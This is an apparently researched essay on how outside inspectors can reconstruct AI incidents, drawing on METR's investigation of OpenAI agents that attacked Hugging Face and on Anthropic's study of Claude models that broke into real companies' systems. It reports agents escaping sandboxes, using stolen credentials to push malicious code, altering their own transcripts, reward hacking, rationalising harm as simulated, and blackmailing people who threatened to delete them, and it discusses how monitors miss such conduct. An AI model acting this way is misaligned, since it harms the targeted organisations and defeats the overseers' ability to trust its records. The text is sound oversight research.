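On August 31, METR disclosed two security failures from earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers had put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application disabled its login check, and an attacker got an agent on the server to reveal a key for using AI models. The attacker used the key for three weeks, spending credits that a developer had given METR for free. The $600,000 in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* is the credits' commercial value.

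METR was slow to notice the theft because its own tests use so much computing and because it wasn't paying, so it saw no bill showing the extra use. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

The second lapse involved records more directly. In May, a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts could have let an outsider read unpublished test data. The database should have held data only from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive output from non-public ones. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time and tried this part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private. An independent security researcher eventually reported the bug.

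METR took the vulnerable service down for a few days during the attacks, then put it back online without noticing the bug. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and started watching for unusual use of its keys.

METR puts developers' internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, along with model designs and training methods, and does not believe anyone gained access to data in that category. But the lapse in May shows that even an organization that sorts its data carefully can put material in the wrong database. Each copy of an incident record held outside the developer adds another chance of this happening.

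Reading the records on the developer's premises reduces that risk. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI, but they lost access when they left. An agreement could require the developer to preserve the exact files the evaluators used and to let them return to check a disputed point. The evaluators would not need to keep copies, and if they recorded a digital fingerprint of each file, they could detect whether the developer had replaced it.

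### What governments can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand their technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

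Neither article mentions questioning engineers under oath or placing inspectors inside a company. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release HPIM, so it could argue that this exemption puts its HPIM records outside the Commission's authority.

No US law appears to let officials routinely examine an AI developer's files the way bank examiners examine a bank's. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is a weaker basis for inspection than a legal duty. California's SB 53 entitles the state to incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments, but not to the transcripts behind them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for managing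 the most serious risks if they report a grave danger to the attorney general, so the state could get some evidence from them.

CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes another approach, a California bill (SB 813) that proposes a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). For incident records, it matters most whether such a body can demand original files or must accept what a developer gives it.

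State attorneys general can already subpoena records when investigating possible violations of the law, as Alabama's attorney general has done with OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when investigating unfair or deceptive business practices, and police can seize them with a search warrant. A company may withhold communications protected by legal privilege. Each demand applies only to the company that receives it, so an official who wanted Irregular's network logs or Modal's billing records would have to ask those companies separately.

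An attorney general could subpoena OpenAI's ticket from the June 27 alert, if one exists, and OpenAI would have to produce it unless a court excused the company. METR could only have asked for it, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company had investigated. A subpoena for documents would be much less useful to an investigator who wanted to run HPIM again under different conditions, because that would require the checkpoint, OpenAI's computers and software, and probably some help from its engineers.

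## Could an inspector read the records without the engineers?

Outsiders can learn a great deal from an AI developer's transcripts. But in the best test so far, METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, they still needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had chosen the files and how its systems worked. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

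Nobody designed the investigation to answer this question, and it tested only some kinds of record. The investigators read transcripts and the messages agents had left for each other. Their remit did not include how the behavior arose in training, so they had no reason to interpret an engineer's fault notes. The incident was also far larger than most in a developer's files. An inspector with one odd transcript and an employee's note about it would have an easier job.

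### Three visits

The investigators began on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The full copy arrived late on July 31, the last day of the visit, so the investigators had very little time to use it.

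Even so, they quickly saw that they had misjudged the scale of the incident. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Cotra, one of the three, had wrong beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped from their tests separately, and had suspected that press reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled reference to the summaries a model writes for itself during a long task. But the investigators did not yet know how OpenAI had put the data together, and they warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

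On August 5 and 6 they returned to the same roughly 285 transcripts with more time. They rebuilt many of the shared files, estimated when each action had happened, and began matching messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. By then they knew that the agents had names and told each other to hold, go ahead or stop, but they could not tell whether these orders had any effect. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra recalls that this could have been "some sort of weird play-acting".

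For the visit of August 15 and 16, OpenAI used a much simpler search, which collected every transcript from the test between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. The investigators now had transcripts from the agents that wrote nearly all the messages. They could follow a project from the agent that proposed it, through the agents that worked on it, to the result.

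The investigators misunderstood the word PHASEONE until their last visit, in mid-August. It kept turning up in messages and in agents' reasoning, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On that visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent it usually referred to was one of the main organizers and had given out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

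OpenAI's engineers probably could not have looked this up for them, because the agents chose their own names. The engineers had built the test and the servers, but they had no glossary for the language the agents used on the board and were still working out what had happened.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the investigators understood several key points only on the final day of the last visit. They had learned the day before that agents had altered some of the transcripts. If the work had ended on August 6, their report would have included neither the alterations nor the story of PHASEONE.

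### How the investigators noticed that files were missing

Nobody can tell from 285 transcripts alone whether another thousand exist. The investigators found out how much they lacked by comparing the transcripts with a second record, the message board. If an agent posted a message on the board and OpenAI had supplied that agent's transcript, the transcript should contain the action that posted the message.

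During the August 5 visit, they drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find out who wrote only 3 of those 15, or 20 percent. With so few messages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 45 percent. Even at the top of that range, they would have lacked more than half of the relevant activity.

A failed search does not prove that the author is missing, though, because the searcher may have overlooked it. The share of messages that a search traces is roughly

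t = c × d

where c is the share whose authors are in the files, and d is the chance that the search finds an author who is there. OpenAI later looked harder for the same 15 messages and found 6 authors, so the investigators had missed half of those they could have found. OpenAI also drew a larger sample of 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent. It put the true share at roughly 30 percent, which would mean that its own search found about five authors out of every six.

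| Search | Messages checked | Authors found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, 285 transcripts | 15 | 3 (20%) | 7–45% |
| OpenAI, same transcripts and messages | 15 | 6 (40%) | 20–64% |
| OpenAI, same transcripts, larger sample | About 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| Investigators, 1,300 transcripts | 100 | 99 (99%) | 95–100% |

OpenAI's 6 out of 15 left some doubt on its own, because the interval extends well above one half. The sample of 300 removed that doubt. OpenAI reported the result on August 12 and invited the investigators back to see the larger set.

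The investigators repeated the check on that set with 100 messages of all kinds. An analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more it identified the agent but not the action, in most cases because the stored transcript ended too soon or a reset had erased that part. The investigators could therefore distinguish missing agents (about 1 percent) from missing parts of transcripts (about 6 percent). Wijk and colleagues conclude that their set covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can support.

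Outsiders could do this without knowing anything about OpenAI's systems, because anyone can see that a message is missing its author. An inspector could use the same method wherever a developer keeps two records of the same events. For example, each alert about reward hacking should refer to a particular training attempt. An inspector could draw 100 alerts at random and ask for the matching transcripts. If the developer could produce only 30, the inspector would know that most of the transcripts were missing before reading any of them.

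The method works only for agents that left a trace in both places. An agent that read the board but never posted would not show up in a sample of messages. The agents also used at least three other boards on the same server and at least two places on the open internet. OpenAI estimated that the main board held 95 percent or more of the messages on the server, and the investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. Cotra says in the interview that different keyword searches returned slightly different sets of transcripts, and that no simple search would have found every agent involved.

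The copy of the board came from OpenAI, too. A company that wanted to hide an agent could remove both its transcript and its messages, and the check would not detect it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and editing more than a million entries consistently would be difficult. An inspector who expected dishonesty would want at least one of the two records to come from somebody else.

### What OpenAI's staff had to supply

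The investigators established some facts from the files and had to rely on OpenAI for others.

| Fact | How the investigators learned it |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | From the files, with analysis agents |
| The first 285 transcripts were a minority of the relevant activity | From the files; OpenAI then measured the gap more precisely |
| When each action took place | Estimated from the files; OpenAI supplied 20 exact times as a check |
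| How someone had chosen the transcripts | From OpenAI |
| HPIM was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release | From OpenAI |
| The scorer did not check how agents got their answers | Apparently from OpenAI |
| Why many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12 | They never found out |

The most important fact is that the scorer did not check for cheating. The agents expected it to, and a reader with only the transcripts would have had good reason to believe them, because they had read the published paper about the test. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents expected, but somebody who knew the setup had to explain how OpenAI had configured the test.

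Documents might have supplied much of what the engineers explained. The test's configuration files would have shown whether the scorer read transcripts, and a written list of search terms would have shown how OpenAI chose the first batch. Better documentation would therefore remove part of the need for engineers. US airlines already have to keep similar documentation for their flight recorders.

The investigators worked out the missing times of individual actions without help, although the problem looked as if it needed an engineer. They found moments when an agent happened to see the current time and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. Most trials were easy because the known times tend to come in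 clusters, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI's 20 exact times agreed with the investigators' figures to within a few minutes.

By contrast, the investigators spoke to nine researchers and still do not know why a large share of the agents suddenly ended their runs together on July 12. Those agents included all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Cotra guesses that some outside event shut them down. The stop was a turning point in the incident, and someone with the job scheduler's records could probably have explained it in a few minutes. This suggests that access to engineers helps only if an inspector reaches the right one.

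### Reading with no help at all

Independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, have also tried to understand OpenAI's agents without access to the company. They told Reuters that they found the agents' posts on the German wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They had only the wiki's public record of edits, with no transcripts and no engineers to ask.

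The people who examined the wiki were able to reconstruct much of the activity on it. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that they pieced together 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names over six weeks. In a timeline reproduced by Willison, the first posts appeared on May 24, a moderator cleaned up the site on June 2, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and a last burst of activity followed on July 1 and 2.

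But the researchers could see only what the agents had posted, and acknowledged that they didn't fully understand what the agents had done. They had to guess that the agents belonged to OpenAI, mainly because the agents said so, and OpenAI later confirmed it. The posts stopped abruptly on June 22, and an engineer at OpenAI would know why, but the timeline offers only "presumably because OpenAI shut them down".

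Volunteers have since looked for similar activity elsewhere and traced likely agent posts to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but much of this lacks independent confirmation. They cannot tell which company ran the agents on most of the new sites. Public traces can therefore show that something happened and when, but an outsider needs the developer's files to find out which model was responsible and what instructions it had.

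### Dependence on analysis agents

Nobody could have read the transcripts from beginning to end. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares their length to about 10,000 novels. At seven hours a novel, one person would need about 35 working years to read them, and the investigators had a combined 18 working days.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. They explained each passage they flagged and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated passages and a sample of the rest, and wrote summaries. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts, usually parts an agent had pointed out.

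The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators hardly had time to read the results for some of the twelve behaviors. The investigators also caught several mistakes, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, which sorted messages by topic, confused two topics so often that the investigators merged them.

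The numbers also depended on how the investigators worded their instructions. In one scan, at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier scans with looser criteria found around 50 percent. When the investigators looked for agents that had considered alerting a human, the scan flagged ten passages, but only three to six of them actually showed this. The investigators could check ten passages by hand, but not thousands. An inspector who receives a percentage from an analysis agent should therefore ask for the exact instructions and a sample of the passages it counted.

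When an analysis agent understates bad behavior, the error is harder to notice than a missing file or a wrong number. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", meaning the message board. Albergotti likens this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

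GPT-5.6 Sol was also analyzing events it had taken part in, since about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Cotra says in the interview that their method was "completely not robust" to a model deliberately hiding the most worrying material.

An inspector could reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer and comparing the results. The company might refuse to send raw reasoning to a competitor's servers, but the inspector could run a model with downloadable weights on the company's own machines. Two models can miss the same problems, so people would still have to read a random sample of the transcripts.

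Another reason for people to do some of the reading, as Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph*, is that a person who reads a pile of documents comes away with new questions, while a model answers the ones it was asked. The discovery of the altered transcripts is an example. The investigators' first scan for deception missed the alterations. They came across some while following up the scan's results, and only then wrote a scan to look for more.

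Help from engineers would not have solved the problem of volume, because OpenAI's own staff could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length either. They were also using automatic monitors to search for deception. An engineer can tell an analysis agent what a server does, but still has to trust the agent's account of what happened there.

Stronger models have come out since August and may make fewer of these mistakes. Greenblatt doubts this will be enough, because he thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them. He also lists some advantages the investigators had that later ones may lack, such as agents that reasoned in ordinary language and were not much more capable than people. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised a similar concern about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and described as "less monitorable".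 If a model writes down less of its reasoning, both insiders and outsiders will have less to read.

### A record partly written by its subject

The agents had deliberately altered entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily recognized tests, and the agents usually mentioned in their reasoning what they were doing. This is only partly reassuring, because a reader will find the obvious alterations first.

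The investigators counted 96 altered transcripts, but the true number is probably somewhat higher. They know the scan missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

Wijk and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that anything much worse happened before July 13. First, they saw a wide gap between these small tests and an alteration good enough to hide itself, and would have expected to find some attempts in between. Second, the agents tended to announce their successes on the board, and the investigators noticed no such announcement, although they did not search thoroughly. Both arguments rely on the agents having been open with each other and mostly unconcerned about human readers. They would be much weaker for agents that kept quiet about what they had learned to do.

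An inspector can still use a record that its subject partly wrote. Auditors do this with a company's accounts by asking the company's bank to confirm the balance. An inspector could similarly check a transcript against a record that the model could not write to, such as a log on a separate machine. If 100 actions drawn at random from the transcripts all match the log, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the recorded actions are false. The inspector would also need to check each of the most important actions individually, since a model is more likely to alter those.

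Engineers may be hardest to replace when an inspector needs to know whether the agents could edit a log, because the log itself doesn't show this. Somebody has to know which accounts had permission to change the file at the time, and whether an agent had taken over one of them. At OpenAI, the agents had administrator rights on the package server by July 13 and controlled more of the company's systems by July 19, so a log that was safe from them early in the month may not have been safe later. If a developer kept a dated list of who can write to each log, and regularly copied the logs to a system that no agent can reach, an inspector could do most of this checking from documents.

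### The critics and METR's defense

Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, object that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information, and why almost all the data came from a single week.

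METR replies that OpenAI answered questions readily and shared more data when asked. The investigators stand by their conclusions on the questions they agreed to answer. They also defend using analysis agents, despite the problems, because three people could not otherwise have understood an incident of this size in the time they had. But they say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

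The events of August give both sides some support. On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said they could also proceed with what they had as long as they described its limits. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It assembled the larger set only after the check on the 15 messages showed how much was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so, since it could have published with a caveat instead. But nearly everything the investigators now consider central came from data that OpenAI was free to withhold.

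An inspector with legal powers could have demanded the broader data on August 3, which would have saved some time and removed the dependence on OpenAI's goodwill. Those powers would not have helped anyone understand what PHASEONE meant or deal with the analysis agents' errors, because those problems came from the records themselves. The critics' proposal would therefore work much better for missing files than for files that are hard to understand. Arnold and Llerena seem to recognize this, since their federal body would work with outside specialists.

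Six days was also very short for an incident that took OpenAI's own staff more than a month to reconstruct, and a longer stay might have eliminated some of the mistakes. METR's eight-week investigation at Anthropic should give a better idea of how much outsiders can work out with more time.

### A test of reading without engineers

A developer and an evaluator could measure how much an inspector depends on the engineers to read the records. They would need three teams of equally experienced outsiders and an incident that the developer has finished investigating but has not yet described in public. The first team would receive only the incident files. The second would also get the configuration files, a diagram of the systems, the search terms used to choose the transcripts, and a list of who could write to each log. The third would get all of this and could also question the engineers.

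Each team would answer the same 40 questions and state how confident it was in each answer. The questions should have definite answers, such as which models took part, when a person first noticed the incident, which settings had changed and why the run stopped. Somebody outside the teams would hold the correct answers, which should come from network logs and scheduler records where possible, because the engineers might be wrong too.

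Before the test, the organizers should also remove a third of the transcripts and alter a few entries in the rest, without telling the teams. A team that noticed the gap would show that it could protect itself against a careless or dishonest developer. METR and Redwood did notice a gap, but they had a second record to compare against, so the organizers should run the test both with and without a second record.

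Besides transcripts, the material should include a week of fault notes from a training run, a batch of reward-hacking alerts, an employee's report and a red-team finding, since an inspector would encounter these kinds of record too. The inspector may need engineers to understand the fault notes, which are full of private shorthand, but may not need them for a well-written red-team finding.

The scoring should count confident wrong answers separately from "don't know" answers, because an inspector who is confident and wrong does more harm than one who admits not knowing. With 40 questions, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points between two teams could easily be luck, so the organizers would need several incidents before trusting a small difference. If the team with the paperwork did nearly as well as the team with the engineers, a rule requiring developers to keep that paperwork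 would help an inspector more than a right to interview staff.

METR and Redwood could start without any of this. If they kept a list of the questions they asked OpenAI's nine researchers, they could mark each one that a document could have answered.

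## Does a transcript show why a model acted?

A transcript contains a model's actions and the reasons it wrote down for them, but those reasons can mislead even the company that built the model. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic explained three break-ins by its Claude models. It had the transcripts at the time, but on September 9 it withdrew part of the explanation after more work on them.

### Two explanations of the same incidents

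In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. The operational failure was that the tests had an open internet connection, although their instructions said they were offline. When the models reached real companies' systems, they mostly wrote that the systems were part of the exercise, and Anthropic concluded that the models believed this. It added that there was no perfectly sharp line between the two kinds of failure.

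By August 31, Anthropic was also blaming the models. It still listed as open questions whether they had realized that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. The September assessment settled on two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what they had said.

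The July post already contained evidence against its conclusion. It quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and described how the model then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The two explanations are compatible. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system-related, contextual and cognitive factors. In their terms, the open connection was a contextual factor and the biased reasoning was a cognitive one. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

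### Reading the reasoning again

Anthropic's researchers reviewed the Mythos 5 run and classified what the model had written about the results of its actions. It treated 72 percent of the results as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27 percent were real or simulated. It clearly recognized a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1 percent. At action 81 it wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

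In five places the model wrote that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. These remarks look like indifference, although none came while the model was considering a harmful action. The model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

This method depends on what the model wrote, and models don't write down everything that affects their actions. A reader can see poor reasoning in a transcript but can't tell from it whether the model could have reasoned better.

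To find out, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result without the rest of the transcript and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79 percent of the results. If both sets of percentages cover the same results, then for at least 51 percent of them the model wrote "simulated" during the run and a separate copy answered "real".

The contrast between 79 percent and 1 percent exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model was working on its task. The comparison presumably covers only about 300 of the run's nearly 1,900 actions, since three cases would be just 0.2 percent of the total.

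The same test on an unreleased research model gives a fairer comparison, since that model had generated about 50,000 tokens of debate over whether the internet was real. It had classified 31 percent of the evidence as real, while fresh copies classified 66 percent as real.

### Questioning the model

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at various points and inserted a question from a human. When the cut came shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and to almost zero by around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

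The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers, but in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56 percent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent.

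Anthropic argues that when a model's answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes. This assumes the model had a settled belief. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why a model acted, warns that a model may be "split-brained" and hold a belief at one point in a text but not at another.

Leading questions are also a problem. The researchers told the research model that it had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and asked if this was biased. It agreed at least partly in every answer, and fully in 60 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it knew to be real. In 75 percent of answers, it first said that it had permission, but when asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. A model inclined to agree with its questioner might have given the same answers whatever it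 had "believed" during the attack. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests an explanation more directly. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have made it stop. The researchers edited the transcripts, reran the models from the point of each edit, and had an AI grader judge what the models did.

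| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | Acted outside the test in about 45% of reruns |
| Same | Added signs that the internet was real | Still about 45% |
| Same | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | Reminder of the permitted targets, placed last | 90% stopped |
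| Same | Same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | None | 5.5% backed off within ten actions |
| Same | Made the company look fictional | 0% backed off |
| Same | Inserted a thought that the target was real | 100% backed off |
| Opus 4.7, attacking a real company | None | Acted against it in 69% of reruns |
| Same | Added a record showing a years-old business | 67% |
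| Same | Added a banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Same | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence against the July explanation. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, yet its actions barely changed. A flat statement that the target was real did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. The model therefore took some account of whether the target was real, but it seems to have used any remaining doubt as a reason to continue.

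Permission affected what Opus 4.7 did, but whether it thought the situation was real did not. An inspector who relied on a general explanation such as "the models thought it was a simulation" would have recommended the wrong fix for this model.

In its July post, Anthropic noted as a hopeful sign that its most recent model stopped once it realized that its target was real. The research model's reruns suggest that this was lucky. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were instead closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

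A single transcript can't show how likely a model was to act as it did, because a model may act differently each time it runs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this variability a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Resampling lets an investigator measure how typical the recorded behavior was, but it can't remove the limit.

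Some reruns also suggest that the test itself was partly to blame. When the researchers gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort its task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the run going.

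The edited transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the result of each action. The reruns also began midway through the transcripts, so a model may have continued partly because the earlier text already contained an attack. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edits more than any single percentage because it could not check all of the AI graders' judgments by hand.

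### Looking at internal activity

Anthropic used two tools to compare what Mythos 5 wrote with its internal activity. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns the activity at a given point into a short English description. The other, the template lens, measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

The first tool produced a description like "this is real" at 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions where the model had called its surroundings simulated. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces the same description when the surroundings really are simulated. The second tool found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about a simulation and 8.2 percent of positions in comparable text.

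The researchers also looked for signs of rationalization in the model's answers to their questions, and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 (about 4 percent). Some descriptions portrayed the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions might simply reflect the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. The first tool can also produce made-up details, and the second gives only scores for single words.

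Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, though both depend on the model's account of itself.

### Readers who take the model's side

Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor, which made much the same mistake as Anthropic's staff. The monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions but flagged about half of Opus 4.7's during the attack. Opus 4.7 was the more candid of the two models, having openly written that its target was real.

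Wijk and colleagues found a similar weakness in the analysis agents used in the Hugging Face investigation. These agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

Readers can also be too suspicious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of trials when they threatened to delete it, which looked like self-preservation. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18 percent.

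The essay calls a harmful action misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. Mythos 5's behavior fits neither definition well. The model could recognize each piece of evidence in isolation, but Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

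### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single cause. Its researchers ran 12 test scenarios five times on each model, and an AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2, but several older models scored worse than Mythos 5.

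Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's attempts early in training and 2.0 percent late in training. If reinforcement learning had rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common. In about 1 attempt in 4,000, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, which was true. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

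The most promising lead is that the model's training lacked environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on these environments and one not, and released the one without them. Employees found that version much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior.

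A later experiment supports this. Researchers trained a new version from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using more environments of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. For an inspector, the relevant record would be the decision about which version to release. A list of faults would not have shown this cause, because the training had run as planned.

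In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models might be better behaved, or they might be better at noticing a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point about the separate incident in AISI's own tests.

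### The checkpoint as evidence

An inspector who has only a transcript can read the reasoning, but needs the model that acted to show results to fresh copies, ask follow-up questions or resample. Studying internal activity also requires the model's parameters and tools that work with them. A complete record therefore includes the checkpoint as well as the transcripts.

A different model would be a poor substitute for the one involved in the incident. Anthropic reran several models from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 percent of the time, and Opus 5 did so every time. An inspector who could run only Opus 5 would have concluded that the incident was highly unusual.

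The inspector may also need earlier checkpoints. Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, and nobody could have discovered this drop from the finished model.

To rerun an incident, investigators also need the surroundings in which it happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. These may not be enough if the model used live websites, which will have changed. Another model can imitate the websites' responses, as in some of Anthropic's reruns, but this makes the results less certain.

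According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. METR could not query HPIM, so the explanation that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer rests on the agents' written reasoning, messages and actions.

That account is probably more reliable than Anthropic's first one. The agents' stated reasons matched the projects they organized on the message board, and many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, so they were not simply making excuses. But nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the account. An investigator with HPIM could add a line to the transcripts stating that the scorer checked only the final answer, then count how many agents still joined the attack. If most did, interest in the scorer was not the main reason.

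Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran its own models in it. None of eight production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. The result makes reward hacking a plausible contributor to HPIM's behavior, but it can't show that reward hacking was the cause, because HPIM was trained differently.

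### The comparison with a flight recorder

A skeptic could reply that a flight recorder doesn't show a pilot's motives either. The NTSB was able to investigate the 2017 near miss at San Francisco without the cockpit audio. AI investigators can also recommend many fixes without establishing a model's motives. Whatever Mythos 5 believed, Anthropic could close the internet connection, state which targets were permitted and give models a working way to quit.

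The reply is weaker when someone has to decide whether to keep using the model. Every copy of Mythos 5 has the same parameters, so a tendency that contributed to one incident may affect all of them, whereas one pilot's state of mind reveals little about an airline's other pilots. A developer that blames a misconfiguration may fix the test environment and leave the model unchanged.

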